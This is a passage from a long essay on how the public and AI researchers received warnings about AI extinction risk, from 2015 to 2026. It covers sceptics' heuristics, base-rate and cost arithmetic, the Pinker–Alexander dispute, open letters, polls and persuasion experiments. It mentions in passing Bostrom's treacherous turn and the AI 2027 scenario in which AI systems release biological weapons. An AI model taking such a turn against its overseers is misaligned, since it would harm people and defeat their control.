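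But Ng was arguing against the idea that software would turn evil or become conscious, and the bottle factory in Wiener's example was neither evil nor conscious. In his comparison with Mars, Ng also assumed that the danger was centuries away, which was what people disagreed about. Russell later compared the situation to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

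In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". They won 27% of a public vote, ahead of nine other nominees, including states that banned red-light cameras. ITIF (2016) conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that few people invested as much as Musk in advancing AI. Its president, Robert Atkinson, complained that doomsday talk would frighten policymakers and the public and so reduce support for AI research.

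There is little sign that it did. A month before the award, Musk and others had founded OpenAI, partly because they feared what might happen if another company built powerful AI first. Worry about AI was part of the reason people funded both OpenAI and DeepMind.

### More attention than belief

The publicity got people to notice. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists about 15 outlets that covered the open letter, including the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *Wired*. Ethan Fast and Horvitz later studied thirty years of *New York Times* articles and found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009. They also found that fears of losing control of AI had become more common, but that coverage overall remained more optimistic than pessimistic.

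It is much harder to show that the publicity changed what people believed. When Monmouth University polled Americans in 2015, 44% were worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Without a similar poll from before 2014, nobody can say how many of them Hawking and Musk had persuaded, since some may already have been worried because of films such as *The Terminator*.

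There is better evidence of what researchers thought. The 2016 survey whose inconsistent dates Yudkowsky criticised also described Russell's argument that a very capable AI with a slightly wrong goal would be dangerous. About 70% of those asked thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on the problem then was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only 8% thought it was more valuable. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. Only about a fifth of the researchers invited took part, so the figures are rough. Still, the view they suggest looks much like Fermi's in 1939. Many researchers had heard the warning and gave it some credence, but did not rank it as urgent.

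Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, remembers being in that position when he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he understood the argument intellectually but had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. This may be common, because a researcher who accepts that AI could kill everyone may have to conclude that his work is harmful, and finding a flaw in the argument is more comfortable.

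### Eight reasons not to listen

Researchers also had respectable reasons to spend their time on something else. By 2019 David Krueger was worried about AI himself, but he thought colleagues who had never looked into the danger might be right not to. Nobody can investigate every alarming claim, so people reject most of them quickly, using rules of thumb that usually work. Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, gave eight such reasons for ignoring the danger:

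- The people raising the alarm are outsiders such as Musk and Hawking.
- Every new technology has had its prophets of doom, and life got better anyway.
- Nobody can explain concretely how the disaster would happen.
- The idea comes from science fiction.
- No test could show that it is false.
- Extreme predictions seldom come true.
- The AI systems that researchers train every day are stupid.
- The danger is too far off for anyone to prepare for it usefully.

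Some safety researchers disliked the list. One complained that several items were deliberate straw men, since Krueger knew that experts had also raised the alarm. But Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety, commented that six of the eight items, all except the ones about outsiders and science fiction, still made him distinctly more sceptical even though he knew the arguments. Another reader, who also understood the case, had stayed away from safety research for years because it is hard to do good work without quick feedback on whether an idea is right.

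The rules would have done fairly well on earlier warnings, since they would have rejected both grey goo and Szilard's 1934 scheme. But Szilard's case shows that people who use such rules need to recheck rejected claims from time to time, particularly those rejected as too far off.

A writer on LessWrong later tried to turn the feeling that AI doom is ridiculous into a proper argument. For about 12,000 years, the writer argued, people have produced more and more of what they want, despite wars, plagues and famines. Anyone who says that AI will end this is betting against that trend with only a theory for support, and clever theories about the future often fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Advocates also gain donations and status when others believe them, so listeners should discount what they say.

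The least obvious step is about science fiction. Although many things in science fiction have come true, a claim's resemblance to it is a reason for doubt, because people hear about bad ideas mainly when they make good stories. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts have 1,000 ideas about the future, of which 100 are right. A tenth of the right ideas and a tenth of the wrong ones resemble science fiction, so the resemblance has nothing to do with whether an idea is right. If the public hears about all 100 right ideas but only the 90 wrong ones that resemble science fiction, then only 10 of the 100 science-fiction ideas it hears about are right, whereas all 90 of the others are.

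The economic trend supports the case less than it seems to. Readers pointed out that the curve the writer used climbs towards infinity in about 2047, so even someone who trusts it completely should expect something unprecedented within a few decades. Production could also keep growing without any people. But the step about clever theories holds up well. An educated reader in 1900 might not have found the flaw in the Marxist argument that capitalism would soon collapse, but would still have been wise to doubt it.

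Other doubters examined the argument itself. Katja Grace, who had written about Szilard and fire alarms, divided the case for AI risk into its main claims and looked for gaps in each. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questioned, among other things, whether very capable systems would pursue goals single-mindedly and whether a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous. She also noted that much of the argument seems to apply to corporations, which can do things no individual can and have goals that differ from humanity's, yet haven't destroyed the world. An advocate could answer that corporations consist of people and can't copy themselves quickly. But the comparison does show that being more capable than a person and having the wrong goal is not enough by itself to prove that everyone will die.

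### One alarm in a hundred

Many doubters relied mainly on the base rate. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* made the most extreme version of this argument, saying that since the base rate of human extinction is zero, any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. That can't be right if "zero" means exactly zero. Evidence multiplies the odds a person starts with, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so no evidence could convince someone who started there.

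A more sensible version starts low. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 in 100 alarms about a new technology is right. Suppose also that experts broadly support half of the true alarms but only 5% of the false ones, so that broad support is ten times likelier when the danger is real. Out of 1,000 alarms, 10 are true and 5 of these have the experts' support. Of the 990 false alarms, about 50 have it. The chance that an alarm with broad expert support is true is therefore about

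5 / (5 + 50) ≈ 9%.

So expert support makes the danger about nine times as likely to be real, but it probably still isn't. Someone who disbelieves it at this point is being reasonable, and will be right ten times out of eleven.

It does not follow that he should do nothing. Suppose that the disaster would cost $1 trillion and that a precaution costing $10 billion would halve its probability. (Extinction has no sensible price, but the sum works for smaller disasters.) If the chance of disaster is 1%, the precaution prevents an average loss of

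½ × 0.01 × $1,000 billion = $5 billion,

and isn't worth the money. At 9% it prevents an average loss of $45 billion and is a bargain. The precaution starts to pay for itself at 2%, long before most people would say that they believed the warning. Rabi made the same point to Fermi without the arithmetic.

This reasoning can be abused. If the disaster is large enough, almost any chance above zero would justify almost any expense, a trick Karnofsky had called Pascal's mugging. The precaution matters too. A few million dollars for research is easy to justify at 9%, but halting a technology that might cure diseases would bring much larger losses, including lives. Advocates who go from "you can't rule it out" to a worldwide ban have not weighed those losses.

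The answer also depends heavily on the factor of ten. In 2015 a mild letter about research had broad support, but the claim that AI might cause extinction did not. Krueger's first reason for doubt no longer applied by 2024, when over half of the 1,580 researchers in one survey gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over the future (cited in Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). In the same survey, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 48% in 2016.

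In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, and compared the fear with past panics, such as the belief that lifts caused brain fever. But he said he felt obliged to keep an open mind because Bengio and others he respected had signed a statement about the danger. That seems the right response, since expert support is a reason to look at an argument again but may not be enough to settle it.

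### What the past can't tell us

Advocates have also questioned the base rate, because nobody can look back on an extinction alarm that came true. If 100 civilisations each invented something with a 50% chance of killing everyone in that civilisation, about 50 would survive, and historians in each would find that no invention had ever wiped out their species. With a 1% chance, about 99 would survive, and their historians would find the same. A record with no extinctions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, though philosophers disagree about how much weaker.

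This reply applies only to disasters that leave no survivors, and a dangerous technology would probably cause some smaller disasters and near misses first. It also does not account for the many alarms about lesser harms that proved false.

Another problem is deciding which past alarms to count. The investor Sarah Guo told a conference that people had thought everything from trains to electricity would be the end of the world, but it is hard to find anyone serious who did. Victorian doctors worried that the speed and shaking of trains could drive passengers mad. In the 1880s New Yorkers sensibly demanded that electric companies bury their overhead wires, after several people had died. Neither group expected humanity to die out. In 2008 a man in Hawaii did sue to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that swallowed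 the Earth. Physicists had already checked and could explain why it wouldn't.

Alarms about extinction that leading experts have examined and failed to dismiss are very rare, perhaps too rare to have a base rate. Sceptics can fairly answer that anyone worried about a particular disaster can find some way in which it differs from all the others. Advocates can likewise choose a comparison that suits them, by pointing out that nearly every species that has ever lived is extinct.

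Rules of thumb are for deciding whether to examine an argument. Somebody who has examined it should be able to say which step is wrong, or at least which one seems doubtful, and many who dismissed the warning had not got that far. Krueger believed that some of the reactions he listed rested on misunderstandings. The rules should still count for something afterwards, because an argument can be wrong in a way that nobody has spotted. The LessWrong writer who had tried to turn the feeling of ridiculousness into an argument thought Yudkowsky's theory implied about a 99% chance of disaster. The writer lowered this to about 60% because theories can be wrong in unexpected ways, though most people would lower it much further.

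### Pinker and the experts' numbers

By 2025 the sceptics had made their case mostly in newspapers and on social media. That year Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three of the common arguments so that philosophers could examine them. The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. The second is that human failings, rather than AI itself, are to blame for the danger. The third is that people will have many opportunities to step in before anything irreversible happens. Only the third bears directly on how likely a machine takeover is, and Bostrom's treacherous turn would undermine it. Talk of extinction may well distract people even if the danger is real.

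The psychologist Steven Pinker was the best-known sceptic for most of this period. In 2018 he argued that the constant "drumbeat of doom" is itself harmful. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey doesn't show that warnings made them fatalistic, and the warning about the ozone layer, for one, had led millions of people to change their spray cans. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, replied that many past predictions had been mistaken, but that this didn't justify dismissing every such worry. He thought the case for AI risk was strong enough to deserve at least modest resources.

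Pinker's later criticism was more about method. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he described people who begin with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious step after another. This is a good objection to any long argument, since the probabilities of the steps multiply. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had co-written *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of AI takeover, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thought such debates reward clever put-downs, but he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser.

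His main argument is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising until a machine knows everything. Any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needed only a much simpler claim, that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had been more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and that at some point a later generation would be more intelligent than people. He reminded Pinker that Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger models would stop making silly mistakes in arithmetic, and in 2023 that they would improve exponentially. Alexander added that an OpenAI model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

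Alexander clearly has the better argument about progress, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds. A very intelligent machine would still have to test a new weapon or wait for a factory to be built, which might give people time to notice. How much time they would have is a practical question that can't be answered from either man's definition of intelligence.

Alexander and Pinker also disagree about probability. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) pointed out that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, awarded him a point for the phrase. Pinker is right that nobody has measured these numbers, but calling a scenario preposterous also implies a very low probability, which nobody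 has measured either. Robbins noticed that the two men agree that AI is dangerous, that governments should regulate it and that they should not ban it. They support much the same policy despite their very different probabilities, as the calculation about the $10 billion precaution would lead one to expect.

### Who benefits from the story?

In October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He said its leaders had cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that journalists had few means of challenging them. He complained that when an AI researcher gives a 10% chance of human extinction, the interviewer assumes that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball thought that even debating whether the figure should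 be 10% or 2% conceded too much.

If Ball is right that AI experts would spread the story whether or not it was true, because it flatters them or sells their products, their support is weaker evidence. Suppose, in the invented example, that experts are only twice as likely to support the warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, instead of ten times as likely. The chance that the danger is real then falls from 9% to 2%, and the $10 billion precaution only just breaks even.

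Alexander argues that this kind of charge is false. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no company to promote, and the company leaders who warn of extinction were doing so before they had companies. The history supports him on the second point. Wiener and Good had no products to sell, and the Singularity Institute was warning about superintelligence when nobody could make money from it, so the industry did not invent the story.

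Ball's argument about what the experts know is stronger. A person can be very good at training neural networks without knowing how governments would react to a dangerous one, or how easily a machine could build a weapon. Many AI researchers also learned the argument from the same few books and websites, so agreement among a thousand of them is weaker evidence than a thousand independent measurements would be. Their estimates still have some value, but a factor of ten is probably too generous for some of the claims and not for others.

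### The two sides' forecasts

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) tried to settle the matter by asking which side had predicted better. He had been a scoffer himself. He had agreed when critics called AI a con, laughed in 2024 when ChatGPT couldn't count the r's in "strawberry", and thought that young researchers who devoted their careers to rogue AI were wasting their talent. He changed his mind as AI kept learning to do things that the sceptics had ruled out.

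He compared two forecasters. In 2024, Ed Zitron, a commentator who regards AI as a bubble, had called it a "dead-end technology that has peaked". An engineer who checked 26 of Zitron's predictions found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, had correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks by themselves, and that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots.

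Bregman's comparison is striking but not quite fair, because he matched one of the least accurate sceptics with one of the most accurate people giving warnings. Among those giving warnings, Yudkowsky had been badly wrong about nanotechnology. A proper test would list everybody's forecasts in advance and score them all. Even so, Ng and Pinker, like Zitron, expected much slower progress than there has been.

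A more important weakness, which Bregman partly acknowledged, is that the successful forecasts were about what AI would be able to do. Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to trust him about the next few years of progress, but a weaker reason to believe the part of *AI 2027* in which the machines release biological weapons in 2030, because that depends on what goals AI systems will have and whether people can stop them. Zitron's mistakes were mostly about technology and business, so they are weak evidence against objections like Grace's.

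But much of the case for disbelief was also about progress. Researchers doubted the danger because it seemed too far off and the systems they trained were stupid. Both reasons are much weaker now than when Krueger wrote his list. The poor record of past alarms and the lack of a decisive test are still good reasons for doubt. A sceptic in late 2026 could reasonably think that AI will probably not kill everyone, but could no longer give Ng's reason for leaving the problem to later centuries.

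In a video version of the essay, Bregman told viewers to call their representatives, protest, give money to AI safety organisations and talk to other people about the danger. Kevin Foster, another writer, thought this a ludicrous response to armageddon, and asked in *Do we really need to panic about AI?* (2026) whether anyone who really believed in it would be so passive. The mismatch between the danger and the response probably does make the warning harder to believe. But Szilard, who believed that Germany might build an atomic bomb, also responded modestly, by drafting a letter and asking for $2,000 worth of graphite.

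## Chatbots, open letters and tests of persuasion, 2022 to mid-2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about two months some 100 million people were using it. Most people, who had relied on experts or newspapers to learn how capable AI was, could now ask a machine for a poem or a computer program and judge the result themselves. If they had dismissed the danger of AI mainly because intelligent machines sounded absurd, many should have changed their minds.

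In January 2023, 55% of the 805 Americans polled by Monmouth University were worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% when it asked the same question in 2015. Two in five of those polled in 2023 had not yet heard of chatbots like ChatGPT. The well-known warnings of 2023 came after the poll, so they can't have caused the rise.

### Three warnings in ten weeks

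On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released a more capable model called GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk, Bengio and Russell were among the first thousand or so people to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed.

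The signers interviewed in *Why They're Worried* (2023) had quite different worries. James Koppel, whose main fear was extinction, said he would do a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously". Moshe Vardi valued the letter because technology leaders were publicly admitting that AI was "too important to leave it to the free market".

No major company paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 yet, but it went on improving GPT-4. Musk launched his own AI company in July. Yudkowsky had refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. People in the White House briefing room laughed on 30 March when a reporter asked the press secretary about Yudkowsky's claim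 that everyone on Earth would die without a shutdown.

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at because he had done much of the early work on neural networks and had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio. On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google, after a decade there, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had once thought machines cleverer than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He made no particular demand and considered a pause unrealistic.

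On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a small American charity, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparing the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it at first, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several hundred others followed. The same reporter asked the press secretary about it that day, and this time she answered seriously.

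Signing the sentence committed nobody to anything, which helps explain why the heads of three competing companies all signed it. But officials began to discuss extinction openly. The President of the European Commission quoted the sentence to the European Parliament in September. In November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned possible "catastrophic" harm. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without the statement, since ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

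In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 70% also agreed with the sentence. A year later, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports both figures. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are shown, so real support may have been lower.

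### From a pause to a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, that building superintelligence would kill everyone. They asked for an international treaty to stop anyone from building it, with inspectors watching every large collection of AI chips. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list.

In October the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people eventually added their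 names, but the leading companies kept trying to build superintelligence.

These campaigns got much more publicity than anything the Singularity Institute had managed, but it is unclear how many people looked into them further. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined what people typed into search engines. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot was widely reported. Search data is a crude measure, because few people search for a policy they have just read about, but the suicide does seem to have interested the public more than the letters did.

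### How many people believed it?

Poll results vary widely with the question asked. The table compares six polls: one by YouGov from April 2023, one from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey in which 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, two by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and one from Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory is a Dutch group that tries to alert the public to such dangers.

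| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 US adults | How concerned are you that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 14 April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 US adults | How likely is AI to cause extinction within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
| 31 July to 2 August 2024 | Rethink Priorities, 1,452 British adults | List the three things most likely to cause extinction within 100 years | 9% named AI |
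| 14 to 16 August 2025 | YouGov, 1,128 US adult citizens | Which of these are "the most likely to cause human extinction"? Choose up to three | 16% chose robots or AI |
| 23 to 27 October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 US adults | How likely is the prediction "AI will destroy humanity" to come true "at some point in the future"? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| 2026 | Existential Risk Observatory, 300 US adults | List three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years" | 34% named AI, robots or computers |

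The two polls from April 2023 are compatible, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. The time frame also affects the answers. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely fell to 9% when Rethink Priorities asked about the next 10 years instead of 50.

The 53% figure is correct. It combines the 20% who said AI was "very likely" to destroy humanity with the 34% who said "somewhat likely" (the parts add up to 54 because of rounding). But the question set no deadline, and the published results have no column for people who weren't sure. Asked in the same survey whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or negative, 13% were unsure and 47% said negative, which is fewer than the share who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

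Other answers are just as hard to reconcile. In the same list of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would improve but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% that it would become so intellectually advanced that people could no longer control it. At least

61% + 63% − 100% = 24%

must have called both likely. They may not have been careless. Somebody who has no idea what will happen could give each prediction an even chance and call both "somewhat likely". But then "somewhat likely" means little more than "it could happen", and many of the 53% may have meant that about the end of humanity.

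YouGov's list from August 2025 supports this reading. If AI has more than a 50% chance of causing human extinction, no other cause can be likelier, because extinction can happen only once. Anyone who held that view should therefore have chosen AI first, but only 16% put it among their top three, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change and 22% for an asteroid. Few people answer surveys this logically, but the result suggests that far fewer than half of Americans seriously expected AI to kill everyone.

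People are also more likely to pick AI from a list than to name it unprompted. In Britain 9% named it without prompting in 2024, while about 17% had chosen it from a YouGov list the year before. The list didn't raise every figure, since 58% named climate change unprompted but only 38% picked it from the list. Rethink Priorities offered two explanations. People may not think of AI until they are reminded, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly, until they see it on a pollster's list and decide it is an acceptable answer. The second would be a small example of the embarrassment that Yudkowsky thought was holding people back, but the poll can't show which explanation is right.

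Repeating a question is a better way to measure change. The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans the same open question since December 2022, when 7% mentioned AI. The figure rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The respondents were paid volunteers recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, and don't represent the country. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful, but in a sample of 300, chance alone would rarely produce a ten-point rise. The Observatory suggested that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue systems had contributed. After the December 2025 survey, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a reader told the group that if its aim was awareness, it had nearly finished.

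Concern about extinction moved less steadily. In April 2023, 46% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reported that the share had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults by the end of 2024, and it was back at 43% in June 2025. The availability heuristic predicts a jump that fades, and the spring of 2023 had unusually many alarming headlines. The slow rise in unprompted answers fits Katja Grace's idea of gradual concern better.

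### Did talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics worried more about the harm the warnings might do than about whether they were true. A few days after the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that it ignored what AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* answers them with a principle from risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

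A committee of the British House of Lords thought the apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, terrorist material and disinformation, but it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, also argues on behalf of poorer countries that when rich countries concentrate on extinction, they attract more investment into the digital economy while overlooking people who are already suffering from it.

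Other critics thought the companies wanted the publicity, because an executive who says his product might end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI systems. Later that year Andrew Ng complained that large companies were using the fear of extinction to win rules that would burden their smaller competitors.

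Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each person read either five headlines with their opening lines or nothing. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

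Afterwards, people in the first experiment rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious each would be. Those in the third rated capability, likelihood and seriousness. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, those who had read the extinction headlines should have been less worried about those harms than those who had read nothing.

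Extinction headlines mostly didn't distract readers from AI's present harms. They raised readers' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of its capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four would appear to succeed by luck even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of statistical significance, and the third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop.

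In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Another YouGov survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, found a similar pattern, although it asked about technology in general. It found that 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

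This is good evidence that readers can worry about two things at once, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, who were partly concerned about politicians, journalists and donors with limited time and money. A minister who spends a week preparing for a summit on catastrophic risks can't spend that week on biased hiring software. An experiment on members of the public can't show whether such work gets displaced, and five headlines are also much less exposure than several years of news.

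### What an article or an evening can do

The experiment also showed that a few headlines can raise concern about extinction at least slightly. Longer articles and videos seem to do more. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory showed 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten groups of 50, an article or video about the danger. Participants listed three possible causes of extinction before and afterwards, and estimated the chance that AI would cause it within a century. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of each group mentioned AI for the first time or moved it up their list. Videos worked better than articles.

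The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers without seeing anything. Someone who has just been asked about AI and extinction is likely to have it in mind when asked again. The Observatory also counted only the people who moved AI up their list. If, to use invented figures, a quarter of people moved it up at random when asked a second time and a quarter moved it down, this method would make an article with no effect appear to have persuaded 25% of its readers. The least successful item in the study scored 26%. Counting only rises can't explain the increase in the average estimate, which would include falls, but participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see, and this may have affected their answers.

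One reader pointed out that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated. Another was struck by how well a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking had done, and thought it worked because people saw him as a genius and didn't associate him with a political party. A third instead credited James Barrat, who also appears in the clip and speaks well.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, and this time asked whether they trusted the outlet. Over 80% had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, and about half of the people who saw an item from *The Economist*, CNN or CNBC mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher. Fewer than 60% trusted Fox News, and around 30% of the people who saw one of its two items responded in the same way. This suggests that trusted messengers are more persuasive, as Sandberg's silliness heuristic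 would predict.

But the outlets also carried different stories. Of the two articles from *Time*, Yudkowsky's call to shut everything down raised readers' average estimate of the risk by 11 percentage points, the most of any item, while the other, by two less famous authors, raised it by about 4. The magazine's reputation can't explain that difference. Chance might explain some of it, since with only 50 readers per item, a result of 48% could easily be 14 points too high or too low. A fair comparison of messengers would give everyone the same words under different names. Still, the results show no sign that Yudkowsky's extreme demands put readers off.

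His co-author, Soares, spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes on 11 March 2026, then answered questions from Greg Kestin, a physics teacher there, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, for example that chatbots learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

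The reported medians exaggerate the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the medians are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges. A few people near the middle who moved up one range could shift the median by 20 points. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

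The most interesting result is that newcomers and experts responded differently. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their probability estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. An argument may have most effect on people who haven't heard it before, or newcomers may be more easily swayed by a confident speaker. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

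Nor can we infer much from it about the public. People who attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical, and the median AI researcher had answered 5% to a similar question in 2023. Only about half of the 180 people present answered both surveys. They had just listened to the author, who also co-wrote the study, and there was no control group. Kestin and Soares mention most of these problems.

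### Words, slogans and time

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that language that makes machines sound human, such as "the model thinks", made almost no difference to whether readers feared losing control of AI, expected it to replace workers or thought it good for society. Critics of AI hype often blame such language. Between January and May 2026, several hundred Americans read seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them".

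The researchers also gave 97 people unedited articles about catastrophic risks, to check that reading could change minds in a single session. Afterwards they had a clearly lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about losing control of AI, the danger closest to what the advocates describe, didn't change clearly in either direction. This may be because the questions about control were different before and after, to avoid repetition, and the two sets may not have been equally easy to agree with. This part of the study also had no control group.

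These results are some evidence against the idea that extinction talk is good advertising, since companies are unlikely to want customers to think worse of AI and trust its safety tests less. Investors may react differently, but the experiment didn't include any.

Experts are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes giving AI experts articles about safety, including an extract from Stuart Russell. They generally liked the articles, Russell's most of all, but their opinions shifted only slightly towards concern, too little to rule out chance. This matches what happened with the experts at Harvard, and suggests that the people best placed to change how companies build AI have mostly heard the argument and made up their minds.

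An argument can also be believable without making people want to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 randomly chosen sets of four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

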